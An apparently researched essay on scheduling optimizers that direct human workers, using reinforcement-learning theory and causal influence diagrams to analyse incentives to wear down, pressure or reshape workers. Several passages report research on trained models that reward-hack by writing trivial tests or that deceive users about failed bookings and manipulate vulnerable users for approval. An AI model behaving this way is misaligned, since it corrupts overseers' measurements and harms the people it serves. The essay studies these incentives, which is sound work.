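# Optimizers that direct human workers, and their incentive to change those workers

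## Workers as part of the environment of a scheduling system

Employers now use software for much of what supervisors used to do, including drawing up rosters, assigning and timing tasks, comparing workers and sometimes penalizing them. This is usually called algorithmic management. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines it to include any software, with or without artificial intelligence, that fully or partly automates the traditional tasks of human managers. Some of this software only keeps records. Some of it chooses which order goes to which picker, or which passenger to which driver, to maximize a number such as orders per hour. Software that chooses in this way is an optimizer, and the workers it directs are part of what its choices act on.

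The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 kinds of tool. These range from tools that allocate work schedules to tools that sanction poor performance, and they include monitoring of work speed and of fatigue or alertness. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and in Japan it was 40%. A firm counts as an adopter if it has a single tool of any type, so these figures show how widely firms use management software in general but provide little information about optimizers.

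Surveys that ask narrower questions find much lower rates. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025), a review for the EU agency Eurofound, compares the OECD's 79% with another European employer survey from 2024, in which 9% of establishments reported automatic allocation of tasks, working time or shifts. The review attributes the gap to the OECD's larger firms and broader question. Workers' reports of automatic allocation fall in between. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 70,316 people across the EU. In these, 24% of workers said that a digital system allocates their working time, 21% said that one allocates their tasks, and 5% said that one sets the speed at which they must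 work. Automatic assignment is therefore common, while explicit automatic control of pace is still rare, although a system that issues each task as soon as the last one ends also sets a pace, even if nobody programmed it to.

### One warehouse shift

In a warehouse run by scheduling software, pickers walk the aisles with handheld scanners. The scanner shows an order line, meaning an item and a quantity; the picker fetches it, and the next line appears. Reinforcement learning (RL), the family of methods that trains software by trial and error, has standard terms for this. The software that assigns the lines is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. At each step the agent receives the state, a description of the situation that includes where the pickers are, which orders are waiting and which truck leaves next. It selects an action, such as sending a line to a particular picker,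 and then receives a reward, a single number, which here is the count of lines completed. The policy is the rule that leads from states to actions, and in RL it is learned through training rather than written by hand. The training procedure tries assignments, records the rewards that follow, and shifts the policy towards the assignments that led to more reward.

*Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers* (Krnjaic, Steleac et al., 2022) describes a similar system, built in simulation at the warehouse-equipment company Dematic and the University of Edinburgh. One policy assigns each simulated picker or robot vehicle to a zone of the warehouse, and other policies choose an item location within that zone. Training raises the pick rate, measured in completed order lines per hour.

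How far ahead the software counts its rewards is its horizon. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual formula for the quantity to maximize, the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. An agent with γ = 0 counts only the immediate reward, and Murphy calls it myopic. Setting γ to 1 − 1/T gives a horizon of roughly T steps.

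A hypothetical example shows how an optimizer's time horizon affects a worker. Suppose a picker completes 60 lines an hour. By issuing orders faster, the system can get six more lines in an hour, but the picker tires and completes two fewer in every later hour of the shift. An optimizer that counts only the current hour speeds up every hour, and the eight-hour shift yields 472 lines, fewer than the 480 from leaving the picker alone. An optimizer that counts the whole shift speeds up only in the last three hours, when few hours remain for tiredness to reduce output, and gets 492. The longer horizon spares the picker some pointless strain early in the shift but not the strain at the end. Neither optimizer counts any tiredness that carries over to the next day.

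### State that nobody records

Fatigue affected every result in that example without the software having to measure it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard RL textbook, treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. When the chapter applies the framework to a person, even that person's muscles count as environment. It also requires a properly specified state to include everything about the past interaction that makes a difference to the future. On that definition, a picker's fatigue, pace and compliance (how often the picker follows the assignments) are part of the warehouse's state, whether or not the firm measures them.

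The chapter's example is a can-collecting robot whose battery is either high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait, or go back to recharge. Searching collects the most cans but drains the battery, and if the battery runs out, the robot has to be rescued and receives a reward of −3. In a warehouse, a worker's fatigue corresponds to a low battery, and a break corresponds to recharging. In both cases, the optimizer has a reason to allow recovery only to the extent that exhaustion would reduce its later reward.

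Real systems seldom receive the full state. Murphy distinguishes the hidden state from the agent's partial and noisy observation of it, and notes that different hidden states can produce the same observation. A scanner log of 52 lines in an hour might come from a fast worker who is tired or a slow one who is fresh. The assignment still changes the worker's fatigue, which changes later output, so a training procedure that credits actions with the rewards that follow can learn the pattern without any variable named fatigue.

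A scheduling system can learn to change its workers only if the effect falls within its optimization horizon and its training environment includes that effect. Krnjaic and colleagues define their pickers as identical, and their agents observe locations and order details. A policy trained only on simulated workers who never tire cannot learn to spare them or wear them out, so any such effect on real workers is accidental.

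Designers can also choose a model in which people do not change. In what Murphy calls a contextual bandit, the next situation does not depend on the last action. The standard application is online advertising, where the software treats each page view as a separate problem when it picks an advertisement. An assignment system built this way cannot plan to affect its workers, but its assignments may well affect them.

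### Rules, plans and learning systems

Three kinds of software assign work, and they differ in how an effect on workers can get into the calculation.

The simplest systems follow fixed rules, such as sending the nearest free picker or flagging anyone below 80% of target. Riso and colleagues describe these if-then systems as relatively transparent and easier to audit because they do not adapt. Such a rule does not account for its consequences, but it becomes an optimizer once someone adjusts the 80% threshold to raise output.

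Planning systems forecast demand and then compute the best assignment under a model of the operation. Such a planner accounts for fatigue only if an engineer has modeled how assignments cause it. Otherwise, the planner treats a worker's tenth hour the same as the first.

RL needs no such equation. It can find a profitable effect on workers that no engineer thought of, which is why it gets most of the theoretical attention, but its role in practice is smaller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that companies which run RL in production confine it to a narrow component and keep the surrounding controller or optimizer. It names the dispatch system of DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, as one of the properly documented cases. *GenMatch* (2026), however, generates the whole assignment of ride-hailing orders to drivers, and it beat a production system in every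 city of its live test. It learns to generate assignments by training on completed rides, and it also learns from several kinds of behavioural feedback, which guide the final assignment.

All three kinds direct people today, but in very unequal numbers. The OECD stresses that the tools in its survey are not necessarily AI, and most of the public evidence of RL assigning work to people comes from ride-hailing rather than from warehouse systems such as Amazon's labour balancing software.

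### Lyft's matching of drivers and riders

The American ride-hailing company Lyft has published an unusually full account of how it matches riders with drivers. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) starts with the system Lyft already had. Every few seconds, that system collected all unmatched requests and free drivers, gave each possible pair a weight, and chose the set of pairs with the highest total weight. Pooling requests this way works better than serving them one by one. In the paper's example, pickups for two riders and two drivers take 12 minutes in total if the first rider gets the nearest car, and 8 minutes if the system waits and matches both riders together.

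RL entered through the weights. The state is a driver's place and time, together with local supply and demand. The action is to take a request or stay idle, and the reward is the fare, or zero when idle. From live data the system estimates V(s), the money that an average driver in state s can expect to earn from then on. If one driver who logs on in Oakland at 7 am goes on to make $300 and another $150, the estimate is $225. The weight of a trip is its advantage, the amount by which it improves on that expectation:

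Δ = r + (1 − p)(γᵈV(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the expected fare, p the chance of cancellation, d the length of the trip and s′ the destination. If cancellation is impossible, a $45 trip from Oakland to a place where the driver can expect a further $200, after discounting, has an advantage of 45 + 200 − 225 = $20. After each round of matching, the system updates its estimates from the results and uses them in the next round. Earlier deployments, including DiDi's, had trained on historical data and then left the values unchanged for up to a week.

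Lyft tested the new method by switching it on and off in blocks of time, for a month, in all its regions. It did not give the method to only half its drivers because the better spread of cars would have helped the other half too. Requests with no available driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year, and it extended the method to its whole network in 2021.

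That is good evidence that RL can direct human work at scale and pay for itself, but thin evidence about how it affects the drivers. Azagirre and colleagues, all but one of them current or former Lyft staff, report better earning opportunities for drivers, but their table of results omits hourly earnings and hours driven. Each driver also worked under both methods, so exhaustion or resignations that build up over weeks would barely show up in the comparison. And since the state doesn't include time already spent driving, a driver in the tenth hour and one who has just logged on have the same value at the same location. A later paper on delivery dispatch, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (2026), recommends that companies monitor couriers' waiting time and workload when they put such a system into production, and that they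 set criteria for rolling it back.

### Responding, pushing and two kinds of harm

Lyft's gains came from changing where its drivers were. A trip to a busy district scored higher because it left the driver there. Few people would object to that, but an action that changed a driver's fatigue or willingness to accept work would also affect later reward by changing the driver.

An optimizer responds to worker state when its choice depends on that state, for example, when it schedules a break because a picker is tired. It pushes on worker state when it gains from the change its action causes. The formal test for incentives also follows this path from action to worker state to gain. The same break is both a response to fatigue and a push on it if the system schedules it because rested people pick faster. The picker would welcome that push, so pushing is not always harmful, and its direction has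 to be judged case by case.

*A Two-armed Bandit Framework for A/B Testing* (2025), a statistics paper on how platforms test their policies, notes that subsidies to ride-hailing drivers raise a platform's sales by extending the time drivers spend online, whereas dispatch policies raise them by matching drivers to orders efficiently and improving drivers' locations. A subsidy works by changing how long people work, and the platform would have no reason to pay it without that effect.

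When a push hurts someone, it matters whether the hurt itself raises the objective. In the warehouse example, the extra lines come from the faster pace. The workers' tiredness doesn't raise the score, and lowers it during the shift, so the harm is a side effect. Suppose instead that drivers who have earned little by noon accept worse offers in the afternoon, and a dispatch system learns to withhold good trips in the morning. The harm is then a means, because the system gains from the drivers being short of money.

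Harm that is a side effect and harm that is a means need different remedies. A firm can often reduce a side effect with little loss of output, by counting it in the objective or by finding an assignment that yields the same output with less strain, because the harm contributes nothing to the optimizer's objective. When the harm is a means, removing it reduces output by definition. If the firm blocks one way of keeping workers short of money, say by guaranteeing good morning trips, any other way of doing so remains profitable.

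### The firm as an optimizer

Pressure on workers is much older than the software. Riso and colleagues trace the practice of splitting work into routine tasks to Taylorism, the "scientific management" of the early twentieth century. A firm that maximizes profit has its own reasons to raise the pace of work, and it decides what the software takes as given: how many people to employ, what the quota is, what happens to those who miss it, and which number the system maximizes. A manager can do trial and error by hand, raising a target by 5%, watching output and resignations for a quarter, and keeping the change if the balance is good. The software in such a manager's warehouse may be only a fixed rule and a timer.

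This makes almost any study of working conditions harder to interpret. *Algorithmic management and AI-based systems as a new form of work organisation* (Martín, Jelenko and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 publications and linked algorithmic management to excessive workload, stress, fatigue and accidents. A link this general doesn't show whether the pressure came from a learned policy, a planner with no equation for fatigue, or a quota that the software merely enforced. Telling these apart requires a comparison in which quota and staffing stay the same and only the software changes.

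## When an optimizer gains by changing the people it directs

Before running such a comparison, one can work out on paper whether the software could score higher by changing its workers. The usual tool is a causal influence diagram, which shows a decision, the things it affects and the score it is meant to raise.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) defines a causal influence diagram as a network of arrows that never loops back on itself, with three kinds of node. The decision node is the optimizer's choice, utility nodes are the quantities it maximizes, and chance nodes are all other variables, such as the weather or a person's tiredness. An arrow means that one variable directly affects another, and an arrow into the decision node means that the optimizer observes that variable before it chooses.

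Their running example is a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and wants the students to do well in a test. Posting the lecture changes attendance, and attendance affects the results, so the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance. Illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer's decision has no effect on illness, so the lecturer has no incentive to control it. An earlier definition of incentives counted anything the decision-maker would like to control. Under that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so.

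*Agent Incentives* (2021) calls the narrower idea an instrumental control incentive. Let U be the total utility, X the variable in question and d some alternative decision. Let U(X_d) be the utility that would result if X took the value it would have had under d, while everything else followed from the decision actually made. X carries an instrumental control incentive if, under every optimal policy, there is some possible situation and some d for which

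E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

where both averages are for that situation. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain this with a thought experiment. Suppose the optimizer had two copies of its decision, one that acted on the world only through X and one that acted through everything else. If the copy that acts through X can alter the utility, the incentive exists.

The best shift for the hypothetical picker in the previous section yielded 492 lines. If the picker had tired as though the first hour had been fast, while orders still arrived at normal speed, the total would have been 478. Fatigue therefore carries an instrumental control incentive, and in that first hour it is an incentive to keep fatigue down. The formula uses "≠" rather than ">", so it covers any variable through which the decision raises or lowers the score.

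### A diagram of the warehouse

In a diagram of one shift, the decision is the plan and the utility is output, measured in completed order lines. The plan has arrows to the pickers' fatigue, because some routes are longer and heavier; to their pace, because the scanner can show the next line sooner or later; and to their compliance, because people skip or swap assignments they find unreasonable. Arrows also run from fatigue to pace, from pace and compliance to output, and from fatigue and pace to injury. Injury has no outgoing arrows. Outdoor heat has an arrow to fatigue and no incoming arrows. A fast pace also tires people, but an arrow from pace to fatigue would create a loop, so a fuller diagram would have a separate copy of each variable for every hour.

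These arrows are enough to test for an instrumental control incentive. Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to a utility node. The table shows the test's results first with output as the only utility, then after the firm subtracts a cost for each injury.

| Variable | Output only | Output minus a cost for injuries |
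|---|---|---|
| Pace | Yes: assignment → pace → output | Yes, and also through injury |
| Fatigue | Yes: assignment → fatigue → pace → output | Yes, and also through injury |
| Compliance | Yes: assignment → compliance → output | Yes, by the same path |
| Injury | No: no arrow leaves it | Yes: assignment → fatigue → injury → cost |
| Outdoor heat | No: the assignment cannot affect it | No |

In the left-hand column, injury is a side effect that the optimizer has no reason to cause or prevent. Adding the cost creates an incentive to control injury, which is good for workers, so a "no" in this table is not always better for them than a "yes."

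The optimizer's incentive depends heavily on what the firm subtracts. Firms usually count reported injuries, and workers who expect worse shifts after a report may keep quiet. The diagram then has a path from the assignment through willingness to report to the cost, so the optimizer can gain by making workers less willing to report, without preventing any injuries. The left-hand "no" may also be wrong. If an injured picker is absent for part of the period that the optimizer counts, the diagram needs an arrow from injury to output, and the optimizer has an incentive to avoid injury even without an explicit cost. If the firm replaces injured workers quickly, most of that effect on output disappears.

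The test also does not account for whether an arrow raises or lowers the variable it points to, so it cannot distinguish harm that is a side effect from harm that is a means. The path through fatigue gives the optimizer a reason to avoid tiring people, whereas the path through morning earnings, in the earlier example of the drivers, gives it a reason to keep them short of money. The two paths look the same in the diagram, so distinguishing them requires an estimate of how each variable responds.

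Variables that nobody values for their own sake are easy to leave out of the diagram. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) describes a procedure for building influence diagrams from a causal graph. The procedure gives value nodes only to variables that contribute value of their own, but the paper notes that the others may still matter through their effects. When the objective is output, fatigue and compliance have no value of their own but may affect output, so someone who listed only what the firm pays for would miss them.

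### How far ahead the path runs

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove in *MONA* that, in reinforcement learning, a causal path from an action to an outcome creates a control incentive only if it ends within the agent's horizon. When an ordinary RL agent acts, it has a control incentive on every state and reward from that step to the end of the task. An agent trained only on the current step's reward has none on later states and rewards. An hour-by-hour scheduler therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the fatigue it leaves for the next hour, although it still causes that fatigue.

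MONA is a training method that keeps the short horizon but adds some foresight from an overseer. The agent maximizes its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must not base this score on how the action turned out. In a warehouse, an experienced shift supervisor could give the score.

The experiments compared MONA with ordinary RL. In one of them, a language model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made the second step trivial. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests. Even with only two steps, ordinary training taught the model to use the first to make the later reward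 easier to get. Under MONA, an agent can still gain by making a human overseer expect good results. When Farquhar and colleagues let approval depend on outcomes, the multi-step exploits could return. A supervisor who based scores on last week's output would make such exploits possible again.

A component's short horizon can also be misleading about the whole system. Everitt and colleagues describe a common RL design in which a critic learns to predict reward and an actor chooses the action with the best predicted score. The actor's own diagram has no path through later states, because the actor maximizes only that score. It still behaves as though it were trying to control those states, because the critic's scores already include the later reward. Lyft's matching step is similar. Its weights already include drivers' expected later earnings, so anyone who examined only that step would wrongly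 conclude that the system doesn't optimize for the future.

### Incentives that selection reveals

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied cases in which a learner could improve its score by changing its own input data, but training keeps it from doing so. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's input data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. A news recommender that has to predict clicks can raise its accuracy by getting better at predicting its current readers, or by changing its audience until clicks are easier to predict, for instance by driving away the less predictable readers. Similarly, a system that forecasts each picker's output for the roster can improve its forecasts or make the pickers more predictable, and the accuracy score does not distinguish between the two.

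In their terminology, an incentive is present if the behaviour would raise performance. It is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, and hidden if the learner would not. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. The path test checks only whether an incentive is present.

Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests" to find out which training methods reveal incentives. These are environments so simple that a learner will almost certainly act on any incentive its training reveals. In one, the learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that average zero, and its loss is the squared error. Guessing zero for both is best for the current round, but a guess above 0.5 for one number stops the other from varying in the next round. A learner fails the test if it accepts the small extra loss from such a guess to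 make its surroundings more predictable.

In the other test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that considers only the current reward should defect every time, which counts as a pass. Cooperation means the agent has started to act on its influence over the future.

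Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The reward stayed the same, and each learner still had a horizon of one step, but many populations failed. A learner that happened to cooperate earned more reward in later rounds, so it scored higher at selection and was copied. Larger populations and more frequent selection made failure more common.

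The outer loop's longer horizon only partly explains the failures, which also occurred when selection followed every step. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards, and a learner can wrongly treat it as their cause. Q-learning, a standard RL method, failed the prisoner's dilemma test in three of five runs for this reason, with no outer loop and a discount factor of zero. Setting a system's horizon to one step therefore doesn't guarantee that it will behave as if its horizon were that short.

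Managers can build an outer loop without noticing. Suppose a company runs several versions of its scheduling rule at different sites and every quarter adopts the one with the highest output. No version needs to plan beyond the next order line. If one happens to raise quarterly output by making crews more compliant or driving slow pickers to quit, the company copies it everywhere. The pressure on workers then comes from this selection, and the software at each site may be a fixed rule that doesn't learn.

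Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through parallel copies of the environment. Each learner spends one step in a copy and then moves on, so any benefit from its actions there goes to the next learner. In both unit tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, although small populations with selection after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

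Rotation did not work well in the simulated news service, where articles change readers' interests and their loyalty to the service. The outer loop improved accuracy faster and moved readers' interests further than training without it, but the extra shift appeared only with learners above 60% accuracy. The simulation assumed that articles influence readers, so the result shows that selection can strengthen that influence but not how common it is among real readers.

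Rotation could make fatigue worse, because an optimizer that depends on the same crew's output tomorrow has some reason to let that crew rest today. A scheduling program that will direct another crew tomorrow has no such reason. It is in the same position as an agent that passes the prisoner's dilemma test by taking the extra half point and leaving the loss to whoever plays next. Rotation makes most sense for influences that a firm wants no system to exploit, such as wearing down people's willingness to refuse.

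### When workers' ratings are the reward

A firm that worries about these pressures might reward its scheduler for workers' satisfaction ratings, or for the share of extra shifts they freely accept, as well as for output. But ratings and consent depend on what workers have come to expect, which the scheduler also affects.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematics of RL to this situation. The model adds a variable θ (theta) for a person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ. A person can therefore score the same event differently before and after their cognitive state changes.

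In their main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. He would rate seeing them at −100 and being left alone at +10. After one exposure, he becomes a believer and rates every further exposure at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as they come in, leaving him alone scores higher over two steps, by 20 to 0, but converting him scores higher over three, by 100 to 30. Similarly, a scheduler could gain by keeping an unpopular rota until workers stopped expecting anything better and their ratings recovered. If it kept people short of hours, more of them would accept extra shifts, and the higher acceptance rate would look like consent.

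Carroll and colleagues then apply the same mathematics to a different story. Diana is tired and does not want an AI trainer's nudges to exercise. Once a nudge has worked, Diana is energized and wants more of them. Many people would object to what happened to Bob but approve of what happened to Diana, or at least hesitate to object, even though the states, actions, changes and rewards are identical. A formula that uses only this structure therefore cannot separate welcome influence from unwelcome influence, so someone has to make a moral judgment about the case.

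The paper compares eight objectives for such settings and finds a weakness in every one. Judging everything by the person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in, while judging by the final ones leaves the system free to shape them. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if each of the person's possible selves considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing. In Bob's and Diana's cases, the only policy this objective allows is doing nothing.

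"Doing nothing" is also hard to define at work, because a warehouse without any assignments would stop. The previous rota could serve as the baseline, but a manager's choices shaped it too, and comparing against it would treat any pressure it already put on workers as normal.

Carroll and colleagues use this baseline to define influence. They say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes people's evaluations develop differently than they would have under inaction. This is broader than an instrumental control incentive because it includes changes that bring the system no gain. Applied to injuries instead of ratings, the definition would cover a scheduler whose best plans always injured more people than the old rota did, even if its objective didn't count injuries. The broader definition is often more useful for protecting workers, but the narrower one is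 better for predicting whether the system will find another way to cause the same change if the firm blocks the first.

Shortening an optimizer's horizon doesn't reliably remove its incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues show that a longer horizon makes slow kinds of influence possible and gives them time to increase reward. For a simplified case with two evaluations and a change that cannot be undone, they prove that a sufficiently long horizon makes the influence optimal if the long-run average reward after the change is clearly higher than the best average without it. But a longer horizon can also make the optimizer account for delayed harms. In their example, clickbait raises engagement at once but erodes trust later, so only the short-sighted recommender always chooses it.

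Later experiments showed that training can teach a model to act on such incentives. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from simulated users. The model already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the test situations. Within a few rounds, it learned to respond to booking tool failures by saying that the booking had gone through or by talking the user out of the trip.

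In a version with simulated therapy conversations, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background information suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the population, the model learned to recognize them and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Average ratings would not reveal this. Using another language model to filter the training data helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

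Other language models played the users, so the results don't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. But they show that a learner can find a weakness in a small minority of users and exploit it for reward without being told about it. A roster assistant trained on workers' thumbs-up signals would have the same kind of incentive to find the workers most likely to accept a bad answer.

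### From a possible incentive to a trained system

A positive result from the path test shows only that an incentive is possible. Carey and colleagues prove that a path makes a diagram *compatible* with an incentive, meaning that some set of numbers for the arrows would produce one. In a particular warehouse, the assignment might have almost no effect on compliance, or two paths might cancel out. A missing path is stronger evidence, because in a setting with one decision it rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the graph allows only a yes-or-no answer and leave measuring an agent's degree of influence to future work.

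Both answers depend on having the right arrows. If an engineer forgets that assignments affect compliance, the test will wrongly indicate that the optimizer has no incentive to change compliance. Everitt and colleagues argue that most types of incentive cannot be inferred without a causal model of the environment. An auditor would therefore need more than scanner logs, including evidence from experiments or prior research about how changing assignments affects people.

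An accurate influence diagram of a warehouse may not match the decision problem of the software that directs its workers. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to build incentives into personal AI agents, treats influence diagrams as descriptive and adds that an incentive has no effect on behaviour unless it enters the agent's decision problem. For a policy trained on simulated pickers who never tire, fatigue can enter that problem only if someone retrains the policy on data from a real warehouse.

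*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) measured manipulation by current language models in six environments with several agents and found a related result. In tasks where the manipulator influenced others through commitments, such as promises, an incentive stated in the prompt mattered only if it introduced a new reward structure, not if it restated the objective the task already implied. If this carries over to scheduling, a prompt to "maximize output" would change little for a language model that already assigns shifts for that purpose, while offering it a new bonus for accepted shifts might change a lot.

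Inferring an incentive from behaviour is no easier. If drivers under some dispatch system keep earning little in the mornings, the system may have learned to withhold good trips, or mornings may be slow. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) sets out conditions under which experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal. The observer must see everything relevant and be able to design the environments, and the agent must maximize its objective perfectly and generalize perfectly to new settings. According to the paper, these conditions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives theoretical bounds on what behaviour can reveal about an AI system's decisions, even assuming that a well-specified causal model captures how the system represents the world.

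Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a more fundamental objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that we can measure how well a formal model of goal-seeking fits a system, but can't objectively measure whether the system has a goal. For example, a mouse's movements through a maze may fit the goals of reaching a particular piece of cheese, finding any cheese and relieving hunger. The objection has less force for scheduling software than for chatbots, because engineers write down the scheduler's objective, so nobody has to infer from its behaviour that it maximizes order lines.

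Their other objection is harder to answer. A causal influence diagram has one decision-maker in an otherwise random environment, whereas people make decisions and adapt. Rajcic and Søgaard replace the single mouse with two that watch each other and move at the same time, which creates loops in the graph that the standard method cannot handle. The established remedy is the multi-agent influence diagram, which *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) presents as an extension of the single-agent diagram. The multi-agent diagram also represents the other parties' choices as decisions, and the analyst looks for an equilibrium, in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

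The warehouse diagram treated compliance as a chance node, meaning an outcome that nobody chooses. But pickers partly decide whether to comply and how fast to work, for the sake of pay, rest or keeping the job. Pickers who notice that finishing early brings heavier orders may slow down, and a manager who sees the backlog may override the system. Everitt and colleagues accept that the single-decision test can fail when other parties adapt. An assignment rule that looks profitable given last month's behavior may lose its advantage once pickers work out how it treats them.

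## A worked model of pace, fatigue, replacement and compliance

The direction and strength of an instrumental control incentive depend on the numerical relationships that the arrows in the causal diagram represent. The following model illustrates this with made-up numbers. It has one job, one worker at a time, and an optimizer that sets the worker's pace each week to maximize total output.

| Worker's condition | Choice | Output that week | Condition next week |
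|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Normal pace | 100 | Fresh |
| Fresh | Fast pace | 130 | Worn |
| Worn | Fast pace | 90 | Worn |
| Worn | Normal pace | 80 | Worn |
| Worn | Rest | 0 | Fresh |

An optimizer with a one-week horizon always chooses the fast pace, because 130 is more than 100 and 90 is more than either 80 or 0. It gets 130 units in the first week and 90 in every week after that.

With a two-week horizon, the best plan is a normal week followed by a fast one, which yields 230 units against 220 for two fast weeks. The best longer plans also keep to the normal pace, at 100 units a week, until a fast final week, because the tiredness from that week reduces output only after the plan ends. Over 13 weeks this yields 1,330 units, compared with 1,210 for the one-week planner.

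Mathematicians call this pattern a turnpike, after the fast road that a long journey joins early and leaves late. *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (2012) describes the classical theorem, in which a long optimal plan approaches the best steady level, stays close to it for most of the period and moves away only at the end. The finite-horizon problem in *Turnpikes and Random Walk* (2021) includes a terminal reward, a value for the state at the end of the plan. If the optimizer in the worked model received more than 30 units of credit for handing over a fresh worker instead of a worn one, the sprint would disappear.

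Without that credit, an optimizer that plans one 13-week quarter at a time starts its second quarter with a worn worker. Its best plan is a week of rest, 11 normal weeks and another sprint, which yields 1,230 units, 70 fewer than a steady normal pace would yield. With six weeks left, resting first yields 530 units, while working the worn worker fast throughout yields 540. Planning two weeks ahead is enough to keep a worker fresh, but resting a worn one raises output only in plans longer than seven weeks.

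The sprint depends on a fixed end date. A scheduler that replans every week with a two-week horizon postpones the sprint indefinitely.

Rest is worth scheduling in this model only because it restores output. *Scheduling a Human Channel* (Bastopcu and Ulukus, 2018) instead caps an operator's recent workload, on the grounds that overloaded people perform worse. In its optimal schedule, the operator works without rest until the workload reaches the cap, then alternates rest and work so that each work period ends at the cap. The amount of rest therefore depends on the cap someone chose. In one of the paper's examples, the scheduling period is too short for the operator to reach the cap, so the schedule includes no rest.

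### The price of a fresh worker

Suppose the firm can replace a worn worker with a fresh one at a loss of c units. Fast pace with a replacement every week yields 130 − c, which beats normal pace whenever c is below 30. At c = 10, the optimizer gets 120 units a week and wears out a new person every week. Lengthening the horizon doesn't prevent this, because the objective doesn't include the people who have left.

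Karl Marx described the same threshold in *Capital* (1867). Employers would seem to have an interest in a normal working day, because overwork wears people out sooner and raises the cost of replacing them. But Marx quoted a writer on American slavery who observed that this interest stopped protecting slaves once planters could easily buy replacements from elsewhere, because how long a slave lived then mattered less than how much the slave produced. Marx argued that a constant surplus of job-seekers had the same effect in English industry.

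Weekly replacement is unrealistic, but replacing workers less often raises the threshold. If a fresh worker can keep up the fast pace for n weeks before wearing out, the firm pays c only once every n weeks, and fast pace wins when c is below 30n. Moon et al., in *Manufacturing Productivity with Worker Turnover*, studied factories in China that replace their standing workforce three times a year, or about every 17 weeks. In the model, a firm with that turnover could pay up to about 520 units per replacement, or five weeks of normal output, and still gain from the fast pace. Those workers may have left for reasons other than pace, so the example shows only how quickly the threshold grows.

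The model also treats c as constant, although a firm that hires fast enough can run out of people willing to take the job. Fortune (2022) reported from a leaked memo that attrition at Amazon rose from 123% in 2019 to 159% in 2020, while turnover across American transportation and warehousing rose from 46% to 59%. Engadget reported an estimate from another leaked document that attrition costs Amazon $8 billion a year. An optimizer with a fixed c would miss any increase in hiring costs caused by the pace it set.

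Delay makes replacement less attractive. In *Sequential Hiring of Contingent Workers Through Learning-Based Optimization* (2026), each replacement has a cost and a waiting time, and the old worker stays until the new one arrives. Suppose the worn worker keeps producing 90 units a week for the d weeks before the replacement arrives. The threshold for c then falls from 30 to 30 − 10d, so with a three-week delay even a free replacement brings no gain. A firm that orders replacements in advance avoids this loss.

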